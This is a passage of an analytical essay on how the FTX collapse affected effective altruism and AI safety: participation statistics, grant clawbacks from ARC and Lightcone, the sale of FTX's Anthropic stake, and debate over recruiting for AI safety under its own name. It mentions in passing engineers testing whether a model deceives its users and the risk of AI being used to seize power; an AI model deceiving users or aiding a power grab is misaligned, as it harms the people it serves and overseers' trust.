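Few people disputed that activity had fallen, but several questioned how much of the fall was due to FTX. An employee of 80,000 Hours pointed out that her organisation and, she thought, the movement as a whole had grown unusually fast in the second half of 2022, so some decline from that peak was likely anyway. The organisation's website traffic, newsletter sign-ups and applications for career advice dipped in the first half of 2023, then recovered by the third quarter. It had spent very little on marketing in late 2022, which she thought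 was a significant reason for the dip.

The analysis's author replied that growth in forum use had stopped abruptly rather than gradually, and that newsletter subscriptions and EA Funds donors had begun to decline after long-term growth. Another commenter added that public interest in AI grew enormously in 2023. A movement that had warned about AI for years should have attracted more people that year, so even a lack of growth might have been a bad sign.

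Others blamed inflation and the fall in cryptocurrency prices, which had made some donors poorer. Luke Freeman of Giving What We Can agreed that the economy mattered, because large donations to his organisation had begun to fall in early 2022. But Bitcoin had already lost about two-thirds of its value in the year before FTX collapsed, while the number of EA Funds donors kept growing until December 2022. Falling asset prices also cannot easily explain why people spent less time on a forum.

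Reduced publicity explains some of the figures better than a damaged reputation does. CEA and many other organisations cut back on outreach after the collapse, and fewer advertisements would mean fewer newsletter subscribers even if the movement's reputation were unharmed. Many people subscribed to the newsletter through the introductory web page, so the figures for the two are not independent evidence. But organisations cut their outreach because of FTX, so the resulting loss still counts as harm from the scandal, even though it is weak evidence of what outsiders thought.

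Freeman's own evidence links members' loss of trust to the fall in recruitment. He thought the analysis exaggerated the damage by comparing unusual months, but daily figures showed that new pledges and donors had dropped sharply in mid-November 2022. People who would normally have recommended Giving What We Can to their friends, or to a large audience, had become less willing to do so. This reluctance worried him more than the general public's opinion, and it fits the surveys, in which 38% of members were less likely to associate with the movement publicly and 31% later stopped using its name. The Catholic Church similarly lost donations when the congregations that used to ask for them shrank.

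The scandal probably caused a substantial part of the decline in donors and pledges, but it is unclear how much it contributed to the decline in readership. Much of the harm could have happened even if outsiders' opinions had not changed, because the movement grows by personal recommendation and embarrassed members are less likely to recommend it.

### The recovery since 2025

Participation in CEA's programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024, then grew in 2025. CEA estimated that the number of people who took at least a first step, such as reading several pages of the website or attending an introductory event, rose from 47,000 to 58,000. Its counts for individual programmes vary widely.

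| People taking part | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors who viewed at least three pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked on a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| EA Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Attendees at EA Global conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Attendees at regional EAGx conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
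| Attendees at virtual events | 1,230 | 2,630 | +114% |

University groups recovered as well. In a small pilot programme, completions of introductory fellowships rose from 113 to 235, while the much larger programme for other groups grew only from about 650 to 700. According to *Celebrating wins discussion thread*, EA Global London had almost 1,600 attendees in 2025, making it the movement's largest event until an online conference passed it later that year.

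CEA chose these measures and has an interest in showing growth, but event attendance is fairly hard to exaggerate. The growth required little extra spending overall, which rose by 7% to $21.8 million, or by only 0.4% excluding work CEA had recently taken over. But marketing and communications spending rose considerably, from a low level to about 4% of the total, so some new visitors probably came because CEA advertised more. The forum, which depends heavily on existing members, hardly grew.

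The newsletter's subscriber count gives a rough idea of what the movement has still not regained. It was about 59,500 at the start of December 2022 and almost 64,000 in early 2026, more than before the collapse. If the newsletter had kept adding subscribers at its old rate of 289 a month, it would have had about 70,500. That rate might not have lasted, but a shortfall of around 9% after three years suggests that the scandal seriously interrupted the movement's growth without permanently ending it.

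New people can replace those who left even if no one's trust has been restored. A student who joined in 2025 may have been at school when FTX failed and may know little about it. The recovery is therefore better evidence that the movement can still attract people than that its older critics have forgiven it.

Outside the movement, the most recent national survey found slightly less positive attitudes toward effective altruism. When researchers described it to people who had not heard of it, 57% responded positively in early 2025, compared with 64% in 2024. FTX is an unlikely cause, since the description did not mention it and fewer people remembered the company by then. Positive responses fell most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Negative responses did not increase, but more people had no strong view.

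In November 2026, Robinson told AFP that the movement was "on an up right now", citing attendance at a conference in New York the month before. The same article, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), describes new hostile attention from the Trump administration and parts of Silicon Valley. The 2025 survey predates that political campaign, which has introduced effective altruism to many people who never connected it with FTX.

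## What did the collapse do to AI safety work?

AI safety organisations lost grants, repaid money and hired lawyers because of FTX. Over the same period, from November 2022 to the end of 2024, their field gained more public attention and government support than ever before. The field might have grown faster without the scandal, so its growth does not show that the scandal was harmless.

### How much money did AI safety lose?

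Early coverage made the loss look larger than it was. The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had spent more than $530 million on addressing the dangers of AI. About $500 million of that went to Anthropic, which builds AI models and studies how to make them safe, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic kept this money when FTX failed, because FTX had used it to buy shares, which then belonged to the bankruptcy estate.

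The remaining $30 million or so matches what the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and it classed 76 of them, worth about $20 million, as artificial intelligence. It had given more to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million) and to effective altruism ($34 million). Some of the money for effective altruism probably helped recruit AI safety researchers too.

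If AI had kept its 15% share of the $100 million to $1 billion that the fund planned to give each year, it would have received $15 million to $150 million a year. But much of that money was never available, because FTX had already spent billions of dollars that it owed its customers. The avoidable harm came from promises that led people to hire staff, rent offices or start degrees.

Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) counted more than $13 million in Future Fund grants to university projects on all subjects. One recipient, Korbinian Kettnaker, had begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The fund had promised him $158,000 but had not paid it when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and he left on 1 February. A student could not cover the gap from reserves,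 as a large institution might have.

### Which organisations gave money back?

In the US, a bankrupt company's estate can claw back some gifts the company made up to two years before the bankruptcy, even if the charity acted honestly and has already spent the money. FTX's estate pursued the largest gifts first. By mid-2024 it had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits of all kinds without suing them. The deadline for most new claims in the US passed in November 2024, so many recipients of smaller grants spent two years not knowing whether they would have to repay the money.

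The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human interests, could afford to return its $1.25 million FTX grant because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC explained in *Funding from FTX* that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* lists a grant of the same size, but does not describe it as a replacement. By 2024 ARC had repaid the FTX estate, minus its legal and administrative costs.

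Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, had already spent nearly all of its money. Its head, Oliver Habryka, said in a forum discussion that Lightcone had received about $4 million in FTX Future Fund grants in 2022. He offered the FTX estate about $700,000, a large part of Lightcone's assets. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and sued for about $5 million, including a $1 million property deposit that Habryka said Lightcone had never owned.

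Lightcone was legally part of another non-profit, the Center for Applied Rationality, which was its fiscal sponsor. The estate addressed its demands to the Center and did not distinguish between the two. The Center's other work was therefore exposed to a claim over grants it had not used, as were the projects inside Effective Ventures, which repaid $26.8 million.

Habryka thought bankruptcy law treated charities too harshly and wanted Congress to extend an existing protection for donations. A commenter replied that FTX had made all these payments within about seven months. If charities could keep such gifts, the owner of a failing company could give its remaining money to causes he liked and leave the creditors with nothing. The commenter added that Lightcone had at least used the grants for its charitable work, while FTX's victims had received nothing from them. This is a strong argument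 for some repayment, but it doesn't establish how much an honest charity should repay after spending the money.

Lightcone Infrastructure eventually settled. In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2024, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka reported that it had returned around half of its FTX funding and spent another 15% on legal fees. On $4 million, that comes to about $2 million and $600,000. Lightcone was left with roughly 35% of the grants after doing nearly all the work they were meant to pay for, and the case had taken up most of Habryka's energy for a year.

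The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, according to a court motion reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). In October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court for permission to subpoena information about the payments and any related contracts.

### Who replaced FTX?

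Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million, but FTX was only part of the reason. Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, also stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy was avoiding projects that might damage Moskovitz's reputation, but that most of its AI safety staff still considered LessWrong well worth funding. He was asking readers for money at the time, so he had reason to stress that his former funders still admired the work. He did not blame FTX for Good Ventures' decision, though donors may well have become more careful about their reputations after the scandal.

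FTX had also left Lightcone with higher costs. It never paid directly for Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley, but it encouraged the organisation to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it, and then had to pay $1 million a year in interest. Demand for the venue was higher than expected, and by the end of 2024 Habryka predicted that it would break even in 2025.

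Several donors helped Lightcone survive. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million in 2023. Jaan Tallinn, who had once lent money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on later gifts. He planned to halve his future donations until he had withheld $1.29 million, so the settlement would keep reducing Lightcone's income for some time. Lightcone had more donors than before, but Buterin and McCaleb had both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, and a fall in cryptocurrency prices could still have hurt several donors at once.

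ARC and Lightcone had both received money from the same donor, but the collapse affected them very differently. The harm to an organisation depended more on how much it had already spent and whether another funder was willing to help than on the size of its original grant.

### What happened to the Anthropic shares?

FTX's largest AI investment, a stake of about 8% in Anthropic, eventually helped repay its creditors. FTX and Alameda had bought the stake for $500 million. Bitcoinist reported that the estate sold most of the shares in early 2024 for about $900 million and the rest about two months later for $452 million. The total, about $1.3 billion, was more than two and a half times what FTX had paid and about a sixth of the $8 billion or more that customers had lost.

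Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reported that the buyers of FTX's Anthropic shares stood to gain about $35 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026. The charities that had lost FTX grants had no claim to the shares and received none of this money.

### How did the scandal affect AI safety's standing?

Journalists connected AI safety with the scandal almost immediately. Four days after the bankruptcy filing, *Fortune* published *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022), which explained what AI safety was and why a cryptocurrency fraud might harm it. Some readers probably learned about both the field and its disgraced donor from that article.

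Kahn wrote that many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were effective altruists or shared the movement's view of AI, and that the same was true of some of the billionaires who funded them. He expected that AI safety would lose funding if the movement fell into disrepute, and thought disillusioned students might choose other careers.

Even before FTX collapsed, many researchers in AI ethics, which deals with problems in existing systems such as racial bias, thought AI safety took money and talent away from work on harms that were already happening. Kahn reported that a decline in AI safety research would be "just fine" with them. Kahn partly agreed with them but did not want the world to stop preparing for more powerful AI.

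DeepLearning.AI, founded by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, was more sympathetic. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* condemned FTX's deceit and advised organisations to check their donors. But DeepLearning.AI also said that reducing the harm from AI was crucial, and worried that the organisations doing this work would struggle to replace the money. Neither Kahn nor DeepLearning.AI treated the fraud as evidence that AI safety research was mistaken.

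By April 2023, at least some coverage of FTX gave less prominence to its connection with AI safety and effective altruism. Reuters described the Future Fund's broken promises to academics without naming either one. These articles are too few to show how the press as a whole treated the field, but they suggest that journalists could report the lost grants without discrediting the research. Politicians and technology investors later attacked AI safety more directly through its ties to effective altruism.

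### The field grew anyway

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most celebrated AI researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center had received money from FTX, and although some signatories may not have known this, the connection did not stop it from winning support from people with a lot of reputation to lose.

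Governments also began to pay for AI safety work. In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million, roughly six times what the Future Fund had granted for AI by June 2022. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, when the US government announced its own institute. A year later, an international network of such institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco.

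People and ideas from the existing field reached these new institutions. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, said in an interview quoted by Lightcone Infrastructure that the risks people in China wanted to discuss closely resembled those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. He was unsure whether the forums had influenced them. Public funding also let some researchers work on AI safety without depending on a few philanthropists.

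At the end of 2024, Habryka saw huge new interest from donors who wanted to reduce the risks from AI. But he thought trust within the older community was at a low point, as was its ability to direct the donors' money well.

### Could ChatGPT have hidden the damage?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. ChatGPT made advanced AI familiar to millions of people and gave many of them a reason to worry about it. AI safety would probably have attracted much more attention in 2023 even if FTX had not collapsed.

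Suppose an AI safety fellowship received 100 applications in 2022 and 150 in 2023. If ChatGPT alone would have raised the number to 150, the scandal had no effect on applications. If ChatGPT alone would have raised it to 200, the scandal reduced applications by 50, or a quarter. The fellowship's figures would be the same in both cases.

LessWrong's traffic is similarly hard to interpret. Many of its measures of activity peaked in 2023, which Habryka attributed largely to ChatGPT and to two widely read pieces by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Habryka believed that FTX had reduced activity on sites connected to effective altruism during the same period, but had affected LessWrong much less than the EA Forum or 80,000 Hours. LessWrong's looser connection to the movement may have protected it. But more of its readers come for AI, so it may instead have gained more from ChatGPT.

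One way to separate the effects of the collapse from those of ChatGPT is to look at the 19 days between the two events. A sudden fall in daily donations or sign-ups during that period could not be due to ChatGPT. Giving What We Can saw such a fall in mid-November. Similar figures for AI safety organisations would show only the immediate reaction, because students take longer than 19 days to choose a career, and most grantmakers take longer than that to reconsider a grant.

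Researchers could also compare AI safety organisations that had close ties to effective altruism with those that had few. ChatGPT should have helped both groups, so slower growth among the closely tied organisations could indicate damage from FTX. The comparison would be misleading if ChatGPT brought more attention to one group's work than to the other's, or if the public blamed both groups for the collapse.

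Biosecurity can be compared with AI safety because it was also associated with effective altruism and funded by FTX, but ChatGPT gave people no comparable reason to take up pandemic research. Clawbacks also affected biosecurity. Blockworks reported in *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M* that the university would return all its FTX gifts, which were largely for pandemic prevention and research.

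Interest in pandemics was probably fading by 2023 anyway, so researchers would need to compare biosecurity groups inside and outside the movement. If applications fell by 30% at the groups inside it and by 10% at the others, that would suggest that ties to the movement reduced applications by about 22% (1 − 0.7/0.9). If the scandal reduced AI safety applications by the same proportion and they still doubled, they would have grown to nearly 2.6 times their old level without it.

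Comparing AI safety with animal welfare would help to separate reputational damage from lost grants. Animal welfare was also associated with effective altruism but was not one of the Future Fund's grant categories, so a fall in support there would be more likely to reflect lost trust. However, ChatGPT may have led some people to leave animal welfare for AI safety. If so, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute their departure to FTX.

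In the Rethink Priorities survey of effective altruists, satisfaction fell about equally across causes. The survey cannot replace these comparisons because it measured how members felt about the movement, not how many researchers, donors or officials wanted to work with each cause.

Any loss of recruits would also take years to appear. In a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of people doing promising work on its priorities, including AI safety, respondents cited 80,000 Hours about 125 times as an important influence, university groups 90 times and EA conferences 70 times. Many of these people had therefore come through effective altruism, where recruitment fell after FTX. Habryka estimates that new LessWrong readers who become active contributors usually take three or four years to do so. On that timescale, the number of AI safety researchers at the end of 2024 would barely reflect the students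 FTX had put off in 2023 or those ChatGPT had attracted.

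## Should AI safety recruit under its own name?

Some effective altruists wanted a separate movement for preventing human extinction even before FTX collapsed. In a 2022 debate on the EA Forum, one writer complained that the movement introduced newcomers to the philosopher Peter Singer's ideas first, then persuaded them to care about future generations, and only then got to AI and pandemics. The writer thought most people would respond better to a plain warning that a catastrophe might kill them, but didn't want to abandon the existing approach altogether because it seemed to have brought in Sam Bankman-Fried.

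A year later, FTX's collapse had damaged effective altruism's reputation, and ChatGPT had given AI safety an audience that had never heard of the movement. Forum users disagreed about which mattered more. One long-standing advocate of separate recruitment thought FTX had been a minor influence compared with the new interest in AI.

### The working group of 2023

In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited several of the movement's leaders to discuss whether to recruit less for effective altruism and more for particular causes. The eight members of the group were Berger and three colleagues, two people from CEA, one from 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill. They exchanged memos and gathered a little evidence on how FTX had affected opinion. They met only twice, partly because they struggled to find disagreements that would change what anybody did. Then they filled in an anonymous survey.

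On average, members rated the damage to the brand at 4.5 out of 10, where 5 meant moderate and 10 catastrophic. All ratings fell between 3 and 6. Members also rated how the movement should divide its outreach, on a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 meant outreach only for particular causes. Most chose between 6 and 8, and one chose 3.

The table shows their answers to some of the more specific questions. Existential risks are those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

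| Proposal or claim | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists should stop using the term "effective altruism" | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| At least one EA Global should become a conference on AI or existential risk | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| CEA should run only conferences about particular causes | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| CEA should give the EA Forum a name without "EA" in it | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on existential risk | 5 | 1 | 2 |
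| Much EA outreach understates how far existential risk motivates it, which is a problem | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| The movement should avoid big media campaigns about itself for now | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the group wanted to keep the name but recruit under it less. Their answers are good evidence of what influential people thought, but not of which kind of outreach works, since they had collected very little data on that. Half of them also worked for Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder. Its team for long-term causes already planned to spend proportionally more on recruiting for particular causes, and would have done so without the group.

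An organiser from EA NYC, the movement's New York group, wanted to hear from people who run local groups and meet newcomers. Working with hundreds of people had given the organiser a radically different view of cause-specific recruitment. The objection is fair, because several of the survey's questions depended on how newcomers react, which local organisers see every week. However, the organisers' jobs may also depend on the answer.

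Another reader, who favoured global health, asked whether "cause-specific" outreach just meant outreach for AI safety, and thought a funder should not lead the discussion. The group's most concrete recommendation was a conference on AI or existential risk, which suggests the reader was largely right about the term. That autumn the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of the movement's leaders, invited the wider community to answer similar questions. Only 36 people responded, and the organisers thought they were probably not representative.

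CEA tried the conference idea once. Its 2024 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area focused on global catastrophic risks, partly because its funder had made them a priority (Robinson, *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, 2024). CEA dropped the theme in 2025, and that year's Bay Area conference was the largest EA Global in the US since 2022. These two conferences alone cannot show whether the theme had kept people away.

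### Does AI safety need the movement's ideas?

In September 2023 Tom Barnes posted *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, which he described as rough speculation. He suggested that AI safety should grow among AI and machine-learning researchers, and effective altruism in other causes and as a movement about its own principles, instead of the two growing into each other. Ideally, he thought, effective altruism would relate to AI safety as it already did to global health and animal welfare.

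One reply compared effective altruism to a university, where people learn what they need and then leave to use it. Global health and animal welfare existed before the movement and never depended on it, but AI safety developed within it. On this view, AI safety was ready to leave, and effective altruism would still be useful to those who came next.

A calculation from the 2022 debate helps show which of the movement's ideas AI safety needs. A commenter supposed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, that the AI safety field could cut that risk by a tenth, and that one researcher would do a ten-thousandth of the field's work. The researcher would then have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing everyone's death (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0001). With 7 billion people alive, that would save 7,000 lives on average, without counting future generations.

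Someone can therefore have good reason to work on AI safety without accepting longtermism, caring about animals or giving away a tenth of their income. But they need some altruism, because the same career would reduce their own risk of death by only one in a million. The commenter estimated that getting a Covid vaccine had carried a risk three times as large. Someone might vote for AI regulation out of fear for their own family, but that fear is a weak reason to choose a career.

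Money and status can now partly replace altruism as motives for working in AI safety. MacAskill wrote that by 2025 some technical safety researchers could start on about $1 million a year, including shares in their employer. He contrasted them with public campaigners, who earn much less and attract more hatred.

MacAskill argued in 2022 that a movement should promote its goals and not just the means it currently favours, because the best means can change. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, people may switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help animals. Similarly, people who hear only that AI is powerful and dangerous may decide that the danger is small compared with the benefits to them, and want companies to build it faster. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined only because of AI might have no reason to move to the next most important problem.

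The habit of comparing problems matters most for people who set a field's direction, such as those deciding which dangers a new institute should study. An engineer who tests whether a model deceives its users can do the job well without having compared the importance of AI risk with that of malaria.

### Who would join under each name?

Advocates of a separate name think effective altruism keeps out people who would like AI safety work. One of them complained that newcomers found AI safety "hidden behind donating 10% and going vegan". Another mentioned meeting someone at EA Global London in 2023 who had completed an AI safety fellowship but hadn't realised that the conference would cover AI safety. A campaigner from PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, said the group was not an EA organisation largely because the EA community had been so reluctant to consider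 new approaches.

A separate name would not win over everyone who dislikes effective altruism. In December 2022, a month after FTX failed, the prominent AI researcher Timnit Gebru argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) that the movement was driving AI research towards a race to spread harmful systems. She objected to the research agenda as well as to the people behind it, so she would have had little reason to welcome the same agenda under another name.

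Williams (2026) objects on different grounds in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead, which would require new leaders as well as a new name.

Defenders of recruiting through effective altruism say that it works, and the influences that respondents named in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey support this claim. MacAskill listed well-known AI safety researchers with ties to effective altruism, and reported that others thought people who think like effective altruists were far more useful than other recruits, even in technical work.

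These successes show that the route can produce good researchers, but not that it works better than another would. For years effective altruism supplied many of AI safety's recruits, so many of the field's leading figures would have come through it even if it had been only average at finding talent. A fair test would compare recruits from both kinds of programme who started in the same year with similar qualifications.

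Robinson's career is evidence that some people need the broader movement to bring them to AI safety. A friend spent years trying to interest him in the subject without mentioning effective altruism, and failed. Robinson thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged men in the technology industry. He then joined Open Philanthropy, where he worked on global health and animal welfare among other things, and changed his mind after many hours talking with people who shared his values but not his priorities. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an EA conference in New York, told AFP that the movement's interest in AI had also put him off at first, according to eNCA.

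Robinson also cites a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. This suggests that people change their minds inside the movement, but it doesn't show how many moved to AI safety or how many would have found it without help.

Each side may be right about different people. Suppose a university's effective altruism course attracts 60 students and six later work on AI safety, while an AI safety course would attract 150 and nine would do so. The effective altruism course has the higher rate (10% compared with 6%), but the AI safety course produces more researchers. If four of the six would have taken the AI safety course anyway, running both produces 11 researchers, only two more than the AI safety course alone. The effective altruism course may also produce people who work on malaria or factory farming.

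An organiser who had run effective altruism and existential risk groups at Stanford later helped set up AI safety groups in Boston. According to *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, the organiser thought that recruiting for AI safety was generally more valuable for someone who could recruit well for either AI safety or effective altruism. Rob Gledhill, then at CEA, wanted both kinds of group to exist. In *Why EA community building* (2023), he wrote that AI safety groups would attract people who would not be drawn in by a discussion of doing the most good. But he feared that if all the best organisers chose one kind of group, the other would become irrelevant or disappear.

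### Would scandals stop spreading?

In the earlier model of five causes with a shared name, the expected damage to each cause is 0.09 units a year. If AI safety left and the public stopped connecting it with the others, its expected damage would fall to 0.05, a reduction of 44%. The expected damage to each remaining cause would fall only to 0.08, because it would share a name with one fewer cause. If all five causes are equally prone to scandal, AI safety therefore gains more from its departure than any remaining cause does.

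The other causes gain more if AI safety is the riskiest of the five. Suppose its yearly chance of a scandal is 20%, while the others stay at 5%. The expected damage to each of the others is then 0.12 units while AI safety shares their name and 0.08 after it leaves, a reduction of a third. AI safety's expected damage falls by only a sixth, from 0.24 to 0.20, because most of its risk comes from its own scandals.

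The second version fits 2026 better. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complains that a movement that funded bednets and cheap housing is now known for saying that AI will kill everyone. Many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe this. The movement's other causes can also embarrass AI safety. During a dispute about AI warnings, a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring shrimp to families, a jibe at their interest in animal welfare.

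These figures hold only if a new name stops the public from associating AI safety with the other causes at all. If the new name only halved the share of damage that AI safety received from those causes, the benefit would be half as large.

### Telling recruits what a programme is for

Six of the eight leaders in the working group thought much of the movement's outreach understated how much existential risk motivated it. A student might join a group to reduce poverty without knowing that its funders mainly hoped to find AI researchers. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* makes this charge from outside the movement, both in its title and in its account of the movement's shift from bednets to fears about AI.

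A commenter on Robinson's 2024 post suggested that funders could pay for existential risk groups but should call them existential risk groups. The commenter also argued that funders should not judge organisers of general groups by which causes their members eventually chose, because that would give organisers a reason to push people towards the funder's preferred cause.

But a neutral name can hide a programme's purpose too. In 2025 a critic of the trend towards AI safety groups complained on the EA Forum about BlueDot Impact's AI course. The course's most digestible reading on AI risks discussed discrimination, copyright and privacy before the dangers the critic considered most serious. The critic had met several people who had finished the course but seemed unaware that anyone thought AI might threaten humanity's existence.

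This is anecdotal, and someone worried about discrimination might reasonably object to the critic's ranking of the risks. Still, a programme called "AI safety" can draw students who want fairer hiring software into an organisation whose main aim is to prevent extinction. The organisers have to explain what they mean by safety whichever name they use.

### Would the field lose sight of its goals?

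The same critic thought separation could do deeper harm. People had dropped the language of effective altruism to gain influence that they intended to use against the most serious risks. The critic compared them with young politicians who keep compromising to stay in office and forget why they ran.

The critic illustrated the change with a partly fictionalised account of a retreat held by a local group that had swapped its effective altruism name for a neutral one. Only three or four of the roughly 25 people there were vegetarian or vegan, whereas before 2023 the critic would have expected about 70%. A talk on earning to give drew polite nods and a little offence, and hardly anyone asked which charities worked best. Nearly all the rest of the retreat was about AI.

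A reader described three ways this kind of drift might happen. An organisation might keep gathering influence without ever deciding it was time to use it. Its values might change through small compromises, especially if it hired people who didn't share its original aims and the staff who cared most about them left. Or its staff might want respect. Within effective altruism, people gain status by working on existential risk, but in government and industry they may gain more by working on whatever is in the news.

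Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people and organisations have always had to aim at intermediate outcomes instead of directly at "the good". A malaria charity counts the nets it distributes without asking every month whether malaria is the right problem. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to focus on AI in the same way.

Koehler's reply is persuasive about having a narrow goal, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about drift. A malaria charity can count deaths, which gives it an independent check on whether its nets are working. An AI safety group can count course graduates or meetings with officials, but it has no comparable check on whether it has made a catastrophe less likely. But groups that kept the effective altruism name would have the same problem, so keeping the name is at best a reminder to check for drift.

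The critic did not oppose all rebranding, and accepted that a label's associations can make alliances harder to build. The critic objected mainly to AI safety workers disparaging effective altruism in public, since intelligent outsiders would connect the two anyway.

### What the other causes would lose

Several people who replied to Barnes were more worried that AI safety was harming effective altruism by staying in the movement. One had met people at conferences who worked on global health and were no longer sure the movement was for them. These people had plenty of other places to work. The same commenter estimated that effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, or about 0.6% of the nearly $70 billion spent worldwide on development assistance for health.

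Another global health worker asked the organisers of an EA conference in Boston whether it was worth attending. The organisers expected about 10% of attendees to focus on global health and aimed to give it 15% of the content. That persuaded the worker to apply, but they might not have applied if only 5% of attendees were expected to focus on global health.

By this reasoning, AI safety could help the other causes by leaving, because they would get more main-stage time. At the 2023 EA Global conferences, a third of the main-stage content was not about any single cause. Robinson reports that 64% of the rest was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare.

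But AI safety also brings the movement money, attention and new members, some of whom become interested in the other causes. One commenter suggested that people who had worked on animal causes could correct AI safety's tendency to consider only human interests. Robinson says AI safety advocates have also asked experienced animal campaigners how to press companies to adopt voluntary standards. When institutions split, each cause can lose shared expertise and pay more to run itself.

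Separating AI safety from effective altruism might also make it harder for people in the movement to change their minds. Robinson worried that it already had an echo chamber. Leaders who prioritise existential risk decide what deserves emphasis, and their surveys then help determine who comes to the next leaders' meeting. If AI safety left, the remaining members might consider other causes more fairly, but AI safety workers would meet fewer people who could persuade them that they had chosen the wrong problem. Gledhill thought effective altruism was useful insurance in case the risks from AI differed from what its members expected.

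### MacAskill's third way

By 2025 MacAskill thought that AI safety had its own momentum and institutions, and that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on campuses. He saw two common reactions. Some people regarded effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that had done its work and could fade away. Others wanted it to return to global poverty, animal welfare and effective giving.

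He proposed that effective altruism should instead help society prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. This work would include problems that AI safety groups mostly leave alone, such as how to treat AI systems that might have feelings, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, and who should govern space. He suggested that at least 30% of the movement's teaching material should cover causes beyond its usual four, and that about 15% of its members should work on such causes, rising to 30% or more later.

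MacAskill's plan gives effective altruism a purpose after AI safety becomes independent, because the problems it covers have hardly any fellowships or employers of their own. He admitted that, for the same reason, few people could work on them yet, and most of those interested would have to build careers elsewhere first. But the plan would do little to reassure global health workers who already found the movement too focused on AI. It would also lead the public to associate effective altruism more closely with AI, even if AI safety recruited under its own name.

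That didn't trouble him much. He thought the movement had adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX, asking what was good for its brand instead of what was true, and that this had mainly made its public discussions duller. He expected effective altruism to be controversial whatever it did, so he thought some extra controversy would do it little harm. That may be right for a philosopher who wants a livelier debate, but controversy is a much greater risk for a civil servant who needs colleagues in both political parties.

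### What organisations did with their names

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It kept its name, which had never mentioned effective altruism. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and wanted to act before laws and norms were settled. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), on the organization's website, uses the less precise phrase "within the next decade".

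Readers can still find its old articles on other causes, but it planned to focus almost all new content on AGI and raise its standards for listing jobs unrelated to AGI. It said it was still using the movement's values to decide what mattered, and it gave no sign of wanting to escape the movement's reputation.

One reader asked 80,000 Hours to remain a careers service for all causes and launch its AI work under a different name, arguing that new projects could not quickly replace 13 years of public trust and search rankings. A staff member replied that a separate site was still possible, but that the immediate question was how to use the existing staff and website. The staff member added that the website did not convey how urgent staff thought AI was. Other readers preferred the announcement's honesty because, in their experience, the movement had favoured AI for years without saying so.

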